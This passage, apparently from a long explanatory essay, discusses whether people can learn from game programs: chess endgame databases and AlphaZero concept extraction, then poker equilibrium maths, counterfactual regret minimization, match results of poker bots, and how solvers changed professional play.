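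The researchers attributed this to awe at the complexity of the problem. Some of the ten who didn't answer may just have been busy, since the letter offered them only a chance to contribute. The three who did answer are more informative, because they had made an attempt and none of them wanted his name attached to it.

### Michie's human window

Michie's theory of why such endings resist explanation starts from the idea that programs can play an ending perfectly with different balances of memory and calculation. At one extreme, a tablebase relies entirely on memory. A person could use it, as van Emden and Vellino point out, by looking up each move as if in a telephone directory, but would learn nothing about why the move works. At the other extreme, a program contains little more than the rules of chess and works everything out by searching. Anyone can understand this method, but nobody can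 carry it out in their head, because people lose track after a few layers of moves and replies.

Somewhere in between there may be a method with few enough rules to remember and short enough calculations to perform, such as one that divides the ending into stages and gives each stage its own goal. Michie called this middle region the human window. Whether such a method exists has to be settled separately for each task. If it doesn't, a person can still follow a correct method move by move, but no one can carry out any correct version in their head. Michie and Hayes-Michie called such problems "ultra-complex", meaning that no effective human concepts for them exist or that experts can't construct any.

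Michie cared about this because of cases outside chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its operators on to override the computer if it malfunctioned. The operators couldn't understand how the line behaved and were tempted to intervene when it was running well. In the terms used earlier for Go players, they then moved from distrust to deference without gaining understanding. They learned to leave the line alone, and did so even when they should have intervened.

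Failed attempts to learn an ending don't prove that it has no human window. Browne had only a week, and Roycroft may have missed concepts that somebody else would find. The endings themselves provide stronger evidence. For one arrangement of the kings and rook, Jansen reproduces a chart showing the depth of the position for every square where the queen might stand. A few patterns are visible, such as lower numbers where the queen gives check, but most of the values look random, and Jansen saw no way to explain many of them without going through a large part of the analysis. If an ending is that irregular, any short set of rules will be wrong in many positions.

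However, a player can win without a perfect method. Browne started from a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves, so he could waste 19 moves and still win within fifty. Rules that were slightly wrong in many positions would have been good enough. The human window is therefore wider for winning within fifty moves than for playing perfectly, and Michie's argument is about perfect play. I suspect this is why "partial mastery" recurs in these studies. Roycroft and Browne both fell well short of the database but could still do things that other masters had failed to do.

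Van Emden and Vellino apply the same idea to whole games. They expect that a grandmaster with a decent move in mind won't change it just because a program displays a better one, but might if the program gave reasons. Go professionals, however, have since changed their openings without being given reasons, so an engine's record of winning can evidently be enough to persuade players to adopt a move.

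### Getting the concepts out

If experts couldn't find the right concepts in a database, a program might be able to find them and pass them on. Michie (1982) discusses an early step, a program called ID3 that Ross Quinlan tested on the ending of rook against knight. Masters easily recognise the important patterns in that ending, but programmers had found them practically impossible to write down. ID3 derived them from examples as decision trees.

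By 1988 the Turing Institute in Glasgow, where Michie worked, had a program called CIGOL that could invent new concepts. The researchers tested it on a very simple problem, deciding which positions with two kings and a rook are illegal. A user gave it an illegal position with the white king on c4 and the black king on d5, then another with the kings on c5 and d6. CIGOL first proposed that every position with kings on those two files, and the rook where it stood, was illegal, and the user rejected this. It then proposed a new relation, labelled "p39", that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. When the program prompted the user for a better name, the user called the relation "adjacent".

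The machine produced the concept, and a person had to supply its meaning. That was easy here because everyone who plays chess knows that kings may not stand side by side. With an ending like queen against two bishops, the user might have no name for p39. The project's stated aims included teaching such concepts to human experts, but at the end of 1988 the researchers planned a more modest next step, testing whether teenagers who had never played chess could learn the rule about illegal positions from examples.

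In three books published between 1992 and 1995, the English grandmaster John Nunn worked by hand through more than twenty of the endings that Thompson had computed, looking for principles that a player could use at the board. He had to simplify, and to decide which facts about an ending were worth remembering and which a player could safely ignore. The resulting rules were a human method, different from the tablebase's, but Nunn could check them against the tablebase, which earlier authors had been unable to do. Browne and Roycroft had also started from the machine's moves, but Nunn did so systematically, and he finished confident that more endings would be explained in this way.

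Nunn's confidence applies to some endings more than others. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote of one database win, 262 moves long, that a grandmaster understands its moves no better than a person who learned chess yesterday. Only a test could also show whether a reader who had learned the rules in Nunn's books could beat the database. Browne's two games are still a good model for such a test, since anyone can count the moves lost before and after.

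### Concepts from inside AlphaZero

Lisa Schut and colleagues returned to the problem in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025). They used middlegame positions instead of solved endings, and AlphaZero, whose games had already influenced Carlsen. They therefore judged moves correct by whether they matched AlphaZero's choice.

AlphaZero's neural network converts each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, written as a vector $v$. A position expresses the concept more strongly the further it lies in that direction. To find a concept, they take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with a worse line that it also considered. They look for a vector that satisfies

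$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the network's list of numbers after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ is the same for the worse one. Among the vectors that do this, they favour those with few non-zero entries. The result is something that increases along AlphaZero's plan and not along the alternative, which might be a strategic idea or might be an accident of that one position.

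They then filter the vectors for concepts that are both teachable and new. To check that a concept is teachable, they take an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that doesn't choose the moves in question and train it on positions that express the concept strongly. They discard the concept if the weaker version doesn't learn to choose as the full version does in other positions of the same kind. To check that the concept is new, they keep it only if its vector is easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

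The teachability filter addresses Michie's question by using a neural network in place of a human learner. It usefully removes vectors that are only noise. But a neural network can learn regularities that no person could hold in mind, so a concept that passes may still lie outside the human window. The novelty filter has a similar weakness, because a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in recorded games.

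For each remaining concept, the researchers used the positions that expressed it most strongly as puzzles. Four leading grandmasters first attempted a set of puzzles unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and lines for those positions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often on the second set than on the first.

The improvement is encouraging, but four players is a very small sample. If the lesson had no effect and each player had an even chance of doing better the second time, all four would improve about one time in sixteen. The real chance may be higher, because no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. Players could have improved just by getting used to the format, or by realising that the expected answer was usually a surprising one. The second test also came soon after the lesson, so it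 can't show whether the grandmasters would remember the ideas in a tournament months later. Browne's two games were a week apart, but he spent that week preparing.

The larger problem is that the concept applied in every puzzle. A grandmaster who had learned to look for a quiet move on the far side of the board, whatever the position, might have scored well.

The grandmasters' agreement with AlphaZero doesn't show that they preferred its moves. They knew the moves were AlphaZero's and that it played better than they did, so they had good reason to give its answer even when they liked their own better. When the database contradicted the books on two bishops against a knight, Roycroft could follow the win to its end and see that the books were wrong. The grandmasters had no such proof for a middlegame move and had to rely partly on AlphaZero's reputation.

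## How poker solvers compute a strategy

The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's middlegame moves had to rely partly on its reputation. A poker solver's full strategy is far too large for anyone to check, but poker players can work out a few of the plays it favours, such as betting more than the pot, with some lines of algebra.

### Why a strategy has to mix

In the earlier example, a player bets $100 into a $100 pot with all the cards out. In this version, the bettor's hand is certain either to win or to lose, and only she knows which. The caller has a middling hand that beats only her losing hands. She can bet $100 or give up, and he can call or fold.

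If a bettor holds mostly losing hands and bluffs with all of them, her opponent should always call. Her bluffs then lose money, so she should stop bluffing. He should then fold to every bet, which makes bluffing profitable again. If either player always does the same thing, the other can profit from it. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm's paper on their program Libratus, gives this as one of several reasons why hidden information makes a game harder: an action's value depends on how often the player takes it. In chess, by contrast, a sound move stays sound however often someone plays it.

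The cycle stops only when both players randomise in the right proportions. They are then in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. When two players compete for the same money and take turns in each seat, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each throw a third of the time.

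### Two formulas for the last bet

Call the pot $P$ and the bet $B$. Let $q$ be the share of the bettor's bets that are bluffs. A caller wins the pot and the bet when she is bluffing, and loses the amount of the bet when she isn't. In equilibrium, calling must be worth exactly as much as folding, because otherwise he would always do the better of the two and she would adjust. So

$$q(P+B) - (1-q)B = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{B}{P+2B}$$

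Now let $c$ be the frequency with which he calls. A bluff wins the pot when he folds and loses the bet when he calls. It must be worth exactly as much as giving up, which earns nothing:

$$(1-c)P - cB = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{P}{P+B}$$

If a player bets $100 into a $100 pot, a third of her bets should be bluffs, and her opponent should call half the time. If she bets $200 into the same pot, 40% of her bets (200/500) should be bluffs, and he should call a third of the time.

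How often a player takes each action depends on the choice the other player faces. A player's bluffs earn nothing on average, but they keep her opponent from profiting by always folding to her good hands. Similarly, when a solver's grid shows that a hand is bet 60% of the time and checked 40%, both actions earn the same against the solver's opponent, so a player who always bets the hand loses nothing until an opponent notices.

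An equilibrium strategy doesn't earn as much as possible against a bad opponent. Suppose 30% of the bettor's hands are winners. With $100 bets, at equilibrium she bets all of those and half as many bluffs, for a total of 45% of her hands. The table compares this with two cruder plans.

| Bettor's plan | Average earned if he always calls | Average earned if he always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | $45 | $45 |
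| Bet winners only | $60 | $30 |
| Bet everything | −$10 | $100 |

A bettor who knows that her opponent never folds should stop bluffing and take the $60. If she has misjudged him, she may end up with $30. The equilibrium bettor gets $45 without knowing anything about him, but she also earns nothing extra from his mistakes in this game. In full poker, however, many actions lose money against an equilibrium player.

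### Why a bigger bet can earn more

Let $v$ be the share of the bettor's hands that win. She bets all of them, and adds bluffs until they make up $B/(P+2B)$ of her bets. Winners are then the remaining $(P+B)/(P+2B)$, so she bets $v(P+2B)/(P+B)$ of the time. Since calling and folding are worth the same to the caller, her bets are worth what they would earn if he always folded, which is the pot each time. Her average is therefore

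$$\text{EV} = vP\,\frac{P+2B}{P+B}$$

With $v = 0.3$ and a pot of $100, a $100 bet earns 0.3 × 100 × 300/200 = $45. A $200 bet earns 0.3 × 100 × 500/300 = $50. If nobody could bet, she would win the pot 30% of the time and average $30.

The extra $5 comes from her winning hands. When she bets $100 with a winner, he calls half the time, which adds an average of $50 to the pot. When she bets $200, he calls only a third of the time, but that adds about $67. She can also bluff more often without giving him a profitable call. Each further increase in the bet gains her less, and she can't average more than $60 here at any bet size.

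Programs sometimes bet far more than this. According to a reply in a public question session about Libratus, archived in The Winnower (2017), the program's bets ranged from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot, with extreme sizes where people would never have used them.

The result assumes that the caller never has a hand that beats her winners and can't raise, that she has enough money left to make the larger bet, and that no cards are still to come. It also assumes that both players know how often she has a winner. These conditions are seldom all true, but a player who has followed the calculation knows why a large bet works, which is a better reason to endorse it than a solver's ranking. The player can then look for similar situations.

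### How a program learns from regret

The last betting round of a real poker game involves hundreds of possible hands, several bet sizes and raises, and earlier rounds add the cards still to come. This makes the game too complex to solve with a few equations. Solvers usually use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program plays against itself and tracks what it would have earned by acting differently.

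Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain regret with a game of rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player throws rock, her opponent throws paper, and she loses a dollar. Paper would have drawn, leaving her one dollar better off, and scissors would have won, leaving her two dollars better off. Her regrets are therefore 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. She chooses her next throw at random in proportion to these regrets, so she never plays rock, plays paper a third of the time and plays scissors two-thirds of the time. If she then throws scissors and her opponent throws rock, her regret rises by 1 for rock and by 2 for paper. Her totals are now 1, 3 and 2, so she next plays rock one-sixth of the time, paper half the time and scissors a third of the time.

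An opponent who knew the method could predict her leanings and exploit them. A program avoids this by working out the strategies of both sides before it plays anyone:

1. Both sides start by choosing among their actions with equal probability.
2. At each decision, the program calculates what each action would have earned against the other side's current strategy.
3. It subtracts what the current mix earned, and adds the difference to that action's running total of regret.
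4. It sets the next mix in proportion to the positive totals, ignoring negative ones. If no total is positive, it goes back to equal probabilities.
5. After many rounds, it averages all the mixes it has used.

In the example of the $100 bet into a $100 pot, the bettor gets one of three equally likely hands, one winner and two losers, and always bets the winner. The formulas already show that she should bluff with a quarter of her losing hands and that her opponent should call half the time.

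In round 1, both sides choose at random. Her bluffs succeed half the time, so they earn the same as giving up and she has no regrets. If the caller called every bet over the three deals, he would lose $100 to her winning hand and gain an average of $200 from her bluffs, a profit of $100. Folding every time would earn nothing, and his half-and-half mix earned $50, so his regret is +50 for calling and −50 for folding. He therefore always calls in round 2. The table continues the calculation, with her regrets in dollars per losing hand and his in dollars over the three deals.

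| Round | She bluffs | He calls | Her total regret: bluff / give up | His total regret: call / fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 / 0 | +50 / −50 |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | −50 / +50 | +50 / −150 |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | −150 / +50 | +50 / −50 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | −250 / +50 | +50 / +50 |
| 5 | 0% | 50% | −250 / +50 | 0 / +100 |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | −150 / +50 | −100 / +100 |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | −50 / +50 | −200 / +100 |
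| 8 | 0% | 0% | +50 / +50 | −300 / +100 |
| 9 | 50% | 0% | +100 / 0 | −200 / +100 |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | +100 / −100 | +100 / +100 |

The strategies go through the same cycle as the two players did earlier. She stops bluffing because he calls, he stops calling because she doesn't bluff, and by round 9 she is bluffing again. The program bets losing hands because its totals show that betting them would have paid, even though nobody has told it what a bluff is.

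No single round is close to equilibrium, but over the ten rounds she has bluffed an average of 25% of the time and he has called 40%. These averages are closer to equilibrium than ten rounds would usually produce, and after three more rounds hers is back up to 42%. With two players competing for the same money, the averages eventually settle at an equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot say that people misunderstand this part of the method most often, because they expect the final strategy, rather than the average, to be the answer. Progress is slow because the guaranteed limit on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many.

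"Counterfactual" refers to how the program handles games with several decisions in a row. It weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's play would be to lead to that decision if the player were trying to reach it. Without this weighting, the program would learn little about how to play situations that its current strategy rarely reaches.

### What the programs achieved, and against whom

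Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. In the two-player game, someone who folded every hand would lose an average of 750 of these units per hand, and a professional hopes to win about 50 from weaker opponents. Bet sizes are fixed in limit poker, while no-limit players can bet all their chips.

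| Program | Game | Human opponents | Hands | Program's winnings per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (2015) | two-player limit | visitors to a website | 3.56 million | 170 |
| DeepStack (2017) | two-player no-limit | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 |
| Libratus (2017) | two-player no-limit | 4 specialists | 120,000 | 147 |
| Pluribus (2019) | six-player no-limit | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 |

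Cepheus has the weakest opponents in the table but the strongest claim, because its makers calculated the most that a perfect opponent could win from it, 0.986 units a hand. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, imagine such an opponent playing 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years. He would still have about one chance in twenty of finishing behind, so a lifetime of play couldn't reliably show that Cepheus was imperfect. They call the game "essentially weakly solved" for this reason.

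The computation took 1,579 rounds and 900 years of processor time. It used a variant of CFR that resets negative regret totals to zero, so the solver can return to an action that has done badly as soon as that action would have been profitable. In the table above, which doesn't use the reset, the bettor's regret for bluffing fell to −250 and she needed three profitable rounds to bring it back above zero. With the reset, the current strategy approached equilibrium, so the researchers didn't need to use the average strategy.

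In the solution, the dealer almost never just calls as the first action, which agrees with conventional wisdom. Even with a pair of aces, the dealer makes the last permitted raise in the first round less than 0.01% of the time, whereas some strong players made that raise with a wide range of hands. Bowling and colleagues caution that this is only one equilibrium, and that play may differ in other equilibria.

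No-limit hold'em is far too large to solve in the same way, so the evidence for the other three programs comes mainly from matches. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) recruited *DeepStack*'s professional opponents through the International Federation of Poker. Their average loss of 486 a hand, corrected for luck in the cards, is about two-thirds of what they would have lost by folding every hand, which suggests that some of them were poor at this form of the game or weren't trying hard. Only 11 finished the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play, and only the top three finishers won prizes. The 11 lost less, 394 a hand, and the best of them lost too little to rule out chance.

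Libratus faced stronger opponents. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou specialised in the two-player game, played for a share of $200,000, and had twenty days to look for weaknesses, but all four lost. Libratus updated its strategy each night by computing responses to some of the bet sizes they had used most. These were equilibrium responses rather than attempts to exploit the four players, so the result is good evidence that its general approach beats experts.

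The Pluribus result is less certain. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, gives a standard error of 25 for the average of 48. It reports a p-value of 0.028, but from a one-sided test, which looks only for evidence that the program was winning. The two-sided test that the DeepStack researchers used would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 a hand, with a standard error of 15. Together, the two experiments make it likely that Pluribus was the better player. Facebook AI, which helped develop Pluribus, calculates that if each chip were worth a dollar, the program would have won about $1,000 an hour against the five humans.

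Many players consider it a mistake to open a betting round after only calling in the previous one, but Pluribus did this much more often than professionals do. It learned without human games, so it never picked up the rule from people. Its winning record suggests that the play is not a serious error, but a strategy can win even if parts of it are wrong.

### What a solver takes as given

A commercial solver usually starts in the middle of a hand, whereas Libratus and Pluribus had strategies for the whole game. The user enters the shared cards, the size of the pot, the money each player has left, a range for each player and the bet sizes they may use. The solver then computes an approximate equilibrium for that game, which usually has two players.

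The ranges matter most, because the opponent's range is a guess. In the $100 example, the caller never had a hand that beat the bettor's winners. Suppose instead that he has one a fraction $t$ of the time and always calls with it, and that raises are still not allowed. His total calling frequency stays at $P/(P+B)$, since her bluffs must still break even, but some of those calls now beat her good hands. Each of her winners earns

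$$P + \frac{PB}{P+B} - t(P+2B)$$

With $t$ at 10%, her overall average is $36 for the $100 bet and $35 for the $200 bet. The smaller bet becomes better once $t$ passes one in twelve. A user who believes that her opponent would have raised earlier with all his best hands will set $t$ to zero, and the solver will recommend the larger bet. If he sometimes just called with them, that recommendation is wrong for her actual game, even though the solver calculated correctly from the input she gave it.

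While building Libratus, Brown and Sandholm used small versions of hold'em to compare ways of recalculating a strategy for the last part of a hand. The method they call unsafe assumes that the opponent has followed a predicted strategy up to that point, so his range is known. A solver with fixed ranges makes the same kind of assumption. In one version of the game, the unsafe method cut the amount a perfect opponent could win from 91 units a hand to about 6. In another, it raised the amount from 41 to 397, because the opponent could profit by reaching that point with different hands than predicted.

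Leaving out bet sizes can weaken a strategy as much. In another small game, the researchers gave the program a strategy for only two of the three permitted sizes. A perfect opponent could win 1,465 units a hand when the program treated the third size as one of the other two, but only 119 when it computed a new response. DeepStack considered only two or three bet sizes besides going all in, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that their proof that it comes close to equilibrium doesn't hold with this restriction.

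Players may not notice such weaknesses from their results. A 2009 program that Bowling and colleagues tested lost only 19 units a hand to Cepheus, but a perfect opponent could have won 441. Someone who uses a solver could likewise do well for years with a strategy that has large weaknesses, because their opponents don't know where the weaknesses are.

### More than two players

With three or more players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Brown and Sandholm illustrate one reason with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any equally spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each work out a different one and take their own place in it, two of them may end up side by side, and the result isn't an equilibrium even though each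 player followed an equilibrium strategy. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

CFR is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in games with more than two players, so Brown and Sandholm aimed for Pluribus to beat strong humans consistently instead. A professional who copies its six-player strategy relies on the program's results without proof that the strategy is safe, much like a Go player who copies AlphaGo. Once only two players remain in a hand, she can use a two-player solver, but the ranges she enters come from earlier in the hand, when the guarantee didn't apply.

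## How professional poker changed after solvers

Poker players were reasoning about equilibrium long before they could buy a solver. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed a simplified game with one round of betting and proved that the best strategy includes bluffing, as Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* recounts. David Sklansky's *The Theory of Poker* (1987) used game theory to decide how often to bluff, but its central principle was to play as if the opponent's cards were visible. Bill Chen and Jerrod Ankenman derived equilibria for a series of simplified games in *The Mathematics of Poker* (2006). Frontier Economics' *Nashing in* describes players doing such calculations with little more than pen and paper before software took over. Solvers added detail to a theory that some poker professionals already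 accepted, whereas AlphaGo's moves surprised Go professionals, who had no such theory.

### Counting hands instead of guessing one

Sklansky's principle encourages a player to guess exactly what her opponent holds. A player who thinks in ranges counts the possible hands instead. Suppose an opponent bets $100 into a $100 pot after the last card, and she can beat only a bluff. One seven is on the board, so he can hold a pair of sevens in three ways. He can hold an ace and queen of the same suit, which missed everything, in four ways. If he would bet all of these hands, four of the seven are bluffs, and she should call because she needs to win only one time in three. If he would bluff only when the ace and queen are hearts, one bet in four is a bluff and she should fold.

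In *Shifts In Poker Strategy With Jonathan Tamayo*, a 2021 Card Player interview, the American professional discussed hands from a 2010 tournament mostly in terms of ranges, the sets of hands each player could hold. On a flop (the first three shared cards) of jack, seven and four, he said, the players who had called before the flop were better off than the player who had raised, because their ranges included more hands with a jack. If the jack were an ace, the raiser would be far ahead. The interview doesn't explain what a range is, so its readers presumably knew, which is modest evidence that the idea had spread well beyond specialists, though solvers were not the only reason.

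### Before the flop

Tamayo describes one change that came before solvers. Players traditionally opened by raising to about three times the big blind, but around 2010 good players switched to the legal minimum of twice the big blind. According to Tamayo, "nobody really knew why" it worked. The minimum felt too small to him, so he added an ante to it, an amount he now calls arbitrary.

Simple arithmetic shows why. The table assumes no antes, and the last column assumes that the small blind has folded. Both columns ignore later betting.

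| Raise, in big blinds | How often both blinds must fold for the raise to break even immediately | Chance of winning the big blind needs in order to call |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 22% |
| 2.5 | 63% | 27% |
| 3 | 67% | 31% |

A small raise gives the player in the big blind better pot odds, so she should call with more hands. In 2010 most players didn't adjust, and raisers stole the blinds nearly as often as with a larger raise, for two-thirds of the cost. Tamayo says the small raise worked much better then than it does now, presumably because opponents have learned to call.

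Solvers seem to have sped up other changes. Jason Les, one of the four specialists who lost to Libratus, said around the time of that match that poker had become "much tougher in the last 20 months". Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* reports that he credited analysis tools such as PioSolver. His examples included larger three-bets (re-raises before the flop). Les had played a great many hands against strong opponents, but he gave only his impression of the change.

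Pluribus, which learned without human games, provided independent support for another old rule, that a player should not limp, or enter a pot by just calling the big blind. Brown and Sandholm report that the program experimented with limping early in its training and gradually abandoned it. They make an exception for the small blind, who has already put in half the amount. If everyone else has folded, the small blind pays half a big blind towards a pot of two and needs to win 25% of the time to break even. An earlier player who limps pays a full big blind towards a pot of two and a half and needs to win 40% of the time, with more opponents still to act.

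### Smaller bets, larger bets and more checks

A continuation bet is a bet on the flop by the player who raised before it. Tamayo and his interviewer remember raisers making this bet on close to 100% of flops in 2010, usually for a larger share of the pot than players bet now. By 2021, Tamayo says, raisers often checked instead.

A guide by QuintAce, a firm that bases its advice on its own solver runs, recommends that the raiser make frequent small bets on high flops that offer few chances of a straight or flush. It recommends betting much less often on flops that are low and connected or all of one suit. The raiser's range contains more high cards, so a high flop helps her more often than it helps a player who only called. A bluff of a third of the pot needs to succeed only a quarter of the time to break even, and it loses little when it fails. On a low flop she doesn't have the same advantage,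 so betting every hand is a mistake.

Bets larger than the pot suit a different situation, in which the bettor has either a very strong hand or almost nothing. Players call this a polarised range, and with such a range $200 was a better last bet than $100 in the earlier algebra. Tamayo used the same reasoning to criticise Andy Frankenberger, who bet 175,000 chips three times in one of the 2010 hands. The first bet was about 80% of the pot, but by the last card the pot had grown and the same bet was only about a fifth of it. Tamayo pointed out that a bet of half the pot, or 460,000, would have made more even if the opponent called only half the time, because it would have won 230,000 on average. But Frankenberger won the tournament and $750,000, so he had no reason to doubt the bet from his result.

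The advice about small and large bets can conflict. On a flop of ace, king and six in three suits, QuintAce associates the solver's largest bets with the raiser's advantage in very strong hands, because a caller with two aces or two kings would normally have re-raised earlier. But the guide's rule of thumb recommends a small bet on high flops with few draws, which includes this one. A player who has memorised only the rule would choose the wrong size. Knowing the reasons for both kinds of bet at least gives a player a way to decide between them.

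None of these sources gives figures for how often professionals now bet more than the pot, or for how much smaller their ordinary bets have become. Tamayo's recollection suggests that continuation bets have changed, but the evidence that professionals have adopted very large bets is weaker.

### Leading into the raiser

Players who had called a raise were traditionally advised to check on the next round and let the raiser bet. Betting first, as Pluribus often did, is called donk betting, from "donkey", poker slang for a bad player. When Carnegie Mellon University announced Pluribus in 2019, it said that most people saw the play as weak. Solvers had been on sale for about four years by then, so if their strategies already included donk betting, professionals had been slow to adopt it. Brown hoped that some of Pluribus's strategies would change how professionals played.

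By 2021 Tamayo considered such a bet fine on the right flop. His explanation also helps explain the old advice. Suppose the pot is $100, the caller has a very strong hand, and either player would bet $80. She wins the extra $80 if she checks and her opponent bets, or if she bets and he calls. Leaving aside raises and later rounds, betting first is better only if he is more likely to call than to bet after a check. Against an opponent who always bets, checking can't be worse. If he would bet 40% of the time but call 55% of the time, betting first earns her an average of $44, compared with $32 for checking.

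The rule against donk betting was reasonable against the opponents of 2010. It became worse advice as raisers started checking more flops, which studying with solvers encouraged them to do. Pluribus's play showed that the rule was wrong against opponents like Pluribus, but not that it had been wrong against the opponents earlier teachers had in mind. Because the rule's value depends on the opponents, a player who starts donk betting may only have noticed that hers have changed.

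### Mixing without dice

Good players varied their play to avoid being predictable before solvers existed, but solvers prescribe exact proportions. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) calls solvers "silent oracles" because they might recommend betting 33.4% of the time without explaining why. To bet a hand 60% of the time, a player could glance at a watch and bet only if it shows one of the first 36 seconds of the minute. Remembering the proportions is harder, because there are 1,326 possible two-card starting hands and the proportions change with the board and the betting.

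Darren Elias, one of the two professionals who each played against five copies of Pluribus, considered mixing strategies the program's main strength. Smithsonian Magazine quoted him as saying that people try to do the same, but most can't do it randomly and consistently.

An easier method is to always bet some hands in the range and always check the others. Asked how to play a flop of seven, five and three after calling from the big blind, Tamayo suggested checking hands such as five-four and six-five and betting first with others. An opponent who can't see the cards may face bets about as often as if the player had randomised with every hand. An opponent who sees enough of the player's hands at showdown can still learn the pattern, so the method is safest against strangers.

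### Turning solver output into a strategy people can use

Professionals can't study every situation. There are 22,100 possible flops, or 1,755 if suits are interchangeable, and each has its own strategy for every combination of ranges and bet sizes. Scientific American reports that professionals memorise the solver's recommendations for simple, common situations and look for broader lessons in rare ones. A player might use a solver to analyse the same opening raise on fifty flops, sort the results by how often the raiser bets, and find mostly high flops at one end of the list and mostly low flops at the other. She can use this pattern as a rule and then look for flops that break it.

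Faster software has made this kind of experiment easier. *More Powerful Than Ever* (Pitt, 2026) describes a new feature of the study tool GTO Wizard that solves tournament decisions before the flop for up to nine players. Tournament prizes don't rise in proportion to chips, so a hand worth playing early on may be worth folding when a rival is about to be knocked out. The company says that changing one assumption in older tools could mean waiting about 30 minutes. Pitt reports that it now takes seconds, though his article is close to an advertisement. A player who can change the prizes and immediately see how the strategy changes has a better chance of learning what it depends on.

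Players also drill solver strategies. Bitcoinist's *GTO Strategy Launches*, a promotional article from June 2026, describes a product that deals hands to players, makes them decide against the clock and grades each decision against the solver's solution. The article says the solutions are "not an approximation", which can't be true of full no-limit hold'em. Drilling is also less informative when the solver mixes two actions with the same hand, because either answer is correct and one decision is little evidence of whether the player understands the mixture.

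A better test would use node locking, which GTO Wizard also offers. The user fixes part of one player's strategy, for instance by making him call too often, and the solver recalculates the other player's best replies. A teacher could ask a pupil to predict the changes before the solver runs. A pupil who understood why the equilibrium contains bluffs would expect most of them to disappear against someone who calls too often, but one who had only memorised the equilibrium would have no basis for predicting this.

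Even professionals who understand a strategy may choose a simpler one, giving up a little in theory to avoid larger mistakes later in the hand. In one of the 2010 hands, Jared Jaffee called a raise from the small blind with 14 big blinds left. Tamayo accepted that calling might be right with a few very strong hands, but he thought a calling range there was too hard to play well and recommended going all in or folding. With more chips, he would mostly re-raise from the small blind, again because it is simpler.

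The cost of a simplification depends on the situation. In the earlier example with a $100 pot and winners making up 30% of the bettor's hands, restricting her to a $100 bet instead of $200 cost her an average of $5 a hand. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the strategies professionals use. The Pluribus experiment offers one suggestive case, Chris Ferguson. Brown and Sandholm describe him as playing conservatively and tending to fold in difficult, unfamiliar situations. He lost 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while Elias lost 40. But the standard errors were 20 and 22, so the difference of 15 has a standard error of about 30 and could easily be luck.

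Researchers have also used computers to simplify strategies. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, note that the strongest programs store their strategies in huge files that people can't interpret. They used machine learning to extract one simple rule, and report that it performs significantly better than the best earlier rule and is easy to apply. This resembles the attempts to extract concepts from chess databases.

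### Why professionals depart from the equilibrium

Liv Boeree, a former professional and World Series of Poker champion, told Scientific American that anyone who plays for high stakes without studying solvers would get "eaten alive", and that most players who rejected solvers fell behind. Yet most professionals don't try to follow the solver all the time. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) reports that they generally recommend combining equilibrium play with attempts to exploit opponents, while academics have concentrated on equilibrium.

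In the earlier example of a $100 bet into a $100 pot, if the opponent bluffs 40% of the time instead of the equilibrium third, each call earns an average of 0.4 × $200 − 0.6 × $100 = $20. A player who keeps calling half the time makes $10 per bet she faces, and one who always calls makes $20. But if the opponent notices and stops bluffing, every call loses $100. Igor Kurganov, another former professional, told Scientific American that a player who adjusts to someone's mistake becomes exploitable herself, so he makes fewer such adjustments against opponents he considers as good as he is.

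Players can depart from equilibrium in these ways and still endorse the theory, because equilibrium play is meant for situations where nothing is known about how the opponents think. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) makes this point and concludes that a player with other information, such as records of past play, should use that information. A professional who calls more often against a habitual bluffer needs the equilibrium to know that 40% is too many bluffs. If she kept calling half the time despite being sure of his habit, she might be following the solver without understanding the assumptions behind its answer.

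However, she would need to see his cards after about 200 similar bets to distinguish a bluffing rate of 40% from one of 33% with reasonable confidence, and he usually doesn't have to show them when she folds. Professionals must rely on smaller samples, what they know about similar players, and guesswork. They may still exploit opponents better than programs could at the time of the Pluribus match, since Brown and Sandholm wrote then that programs' methods for doing so needed too many hands to compete with people except in small games. A solver with node locking can work out the best reply to a habit once the user has identified it.

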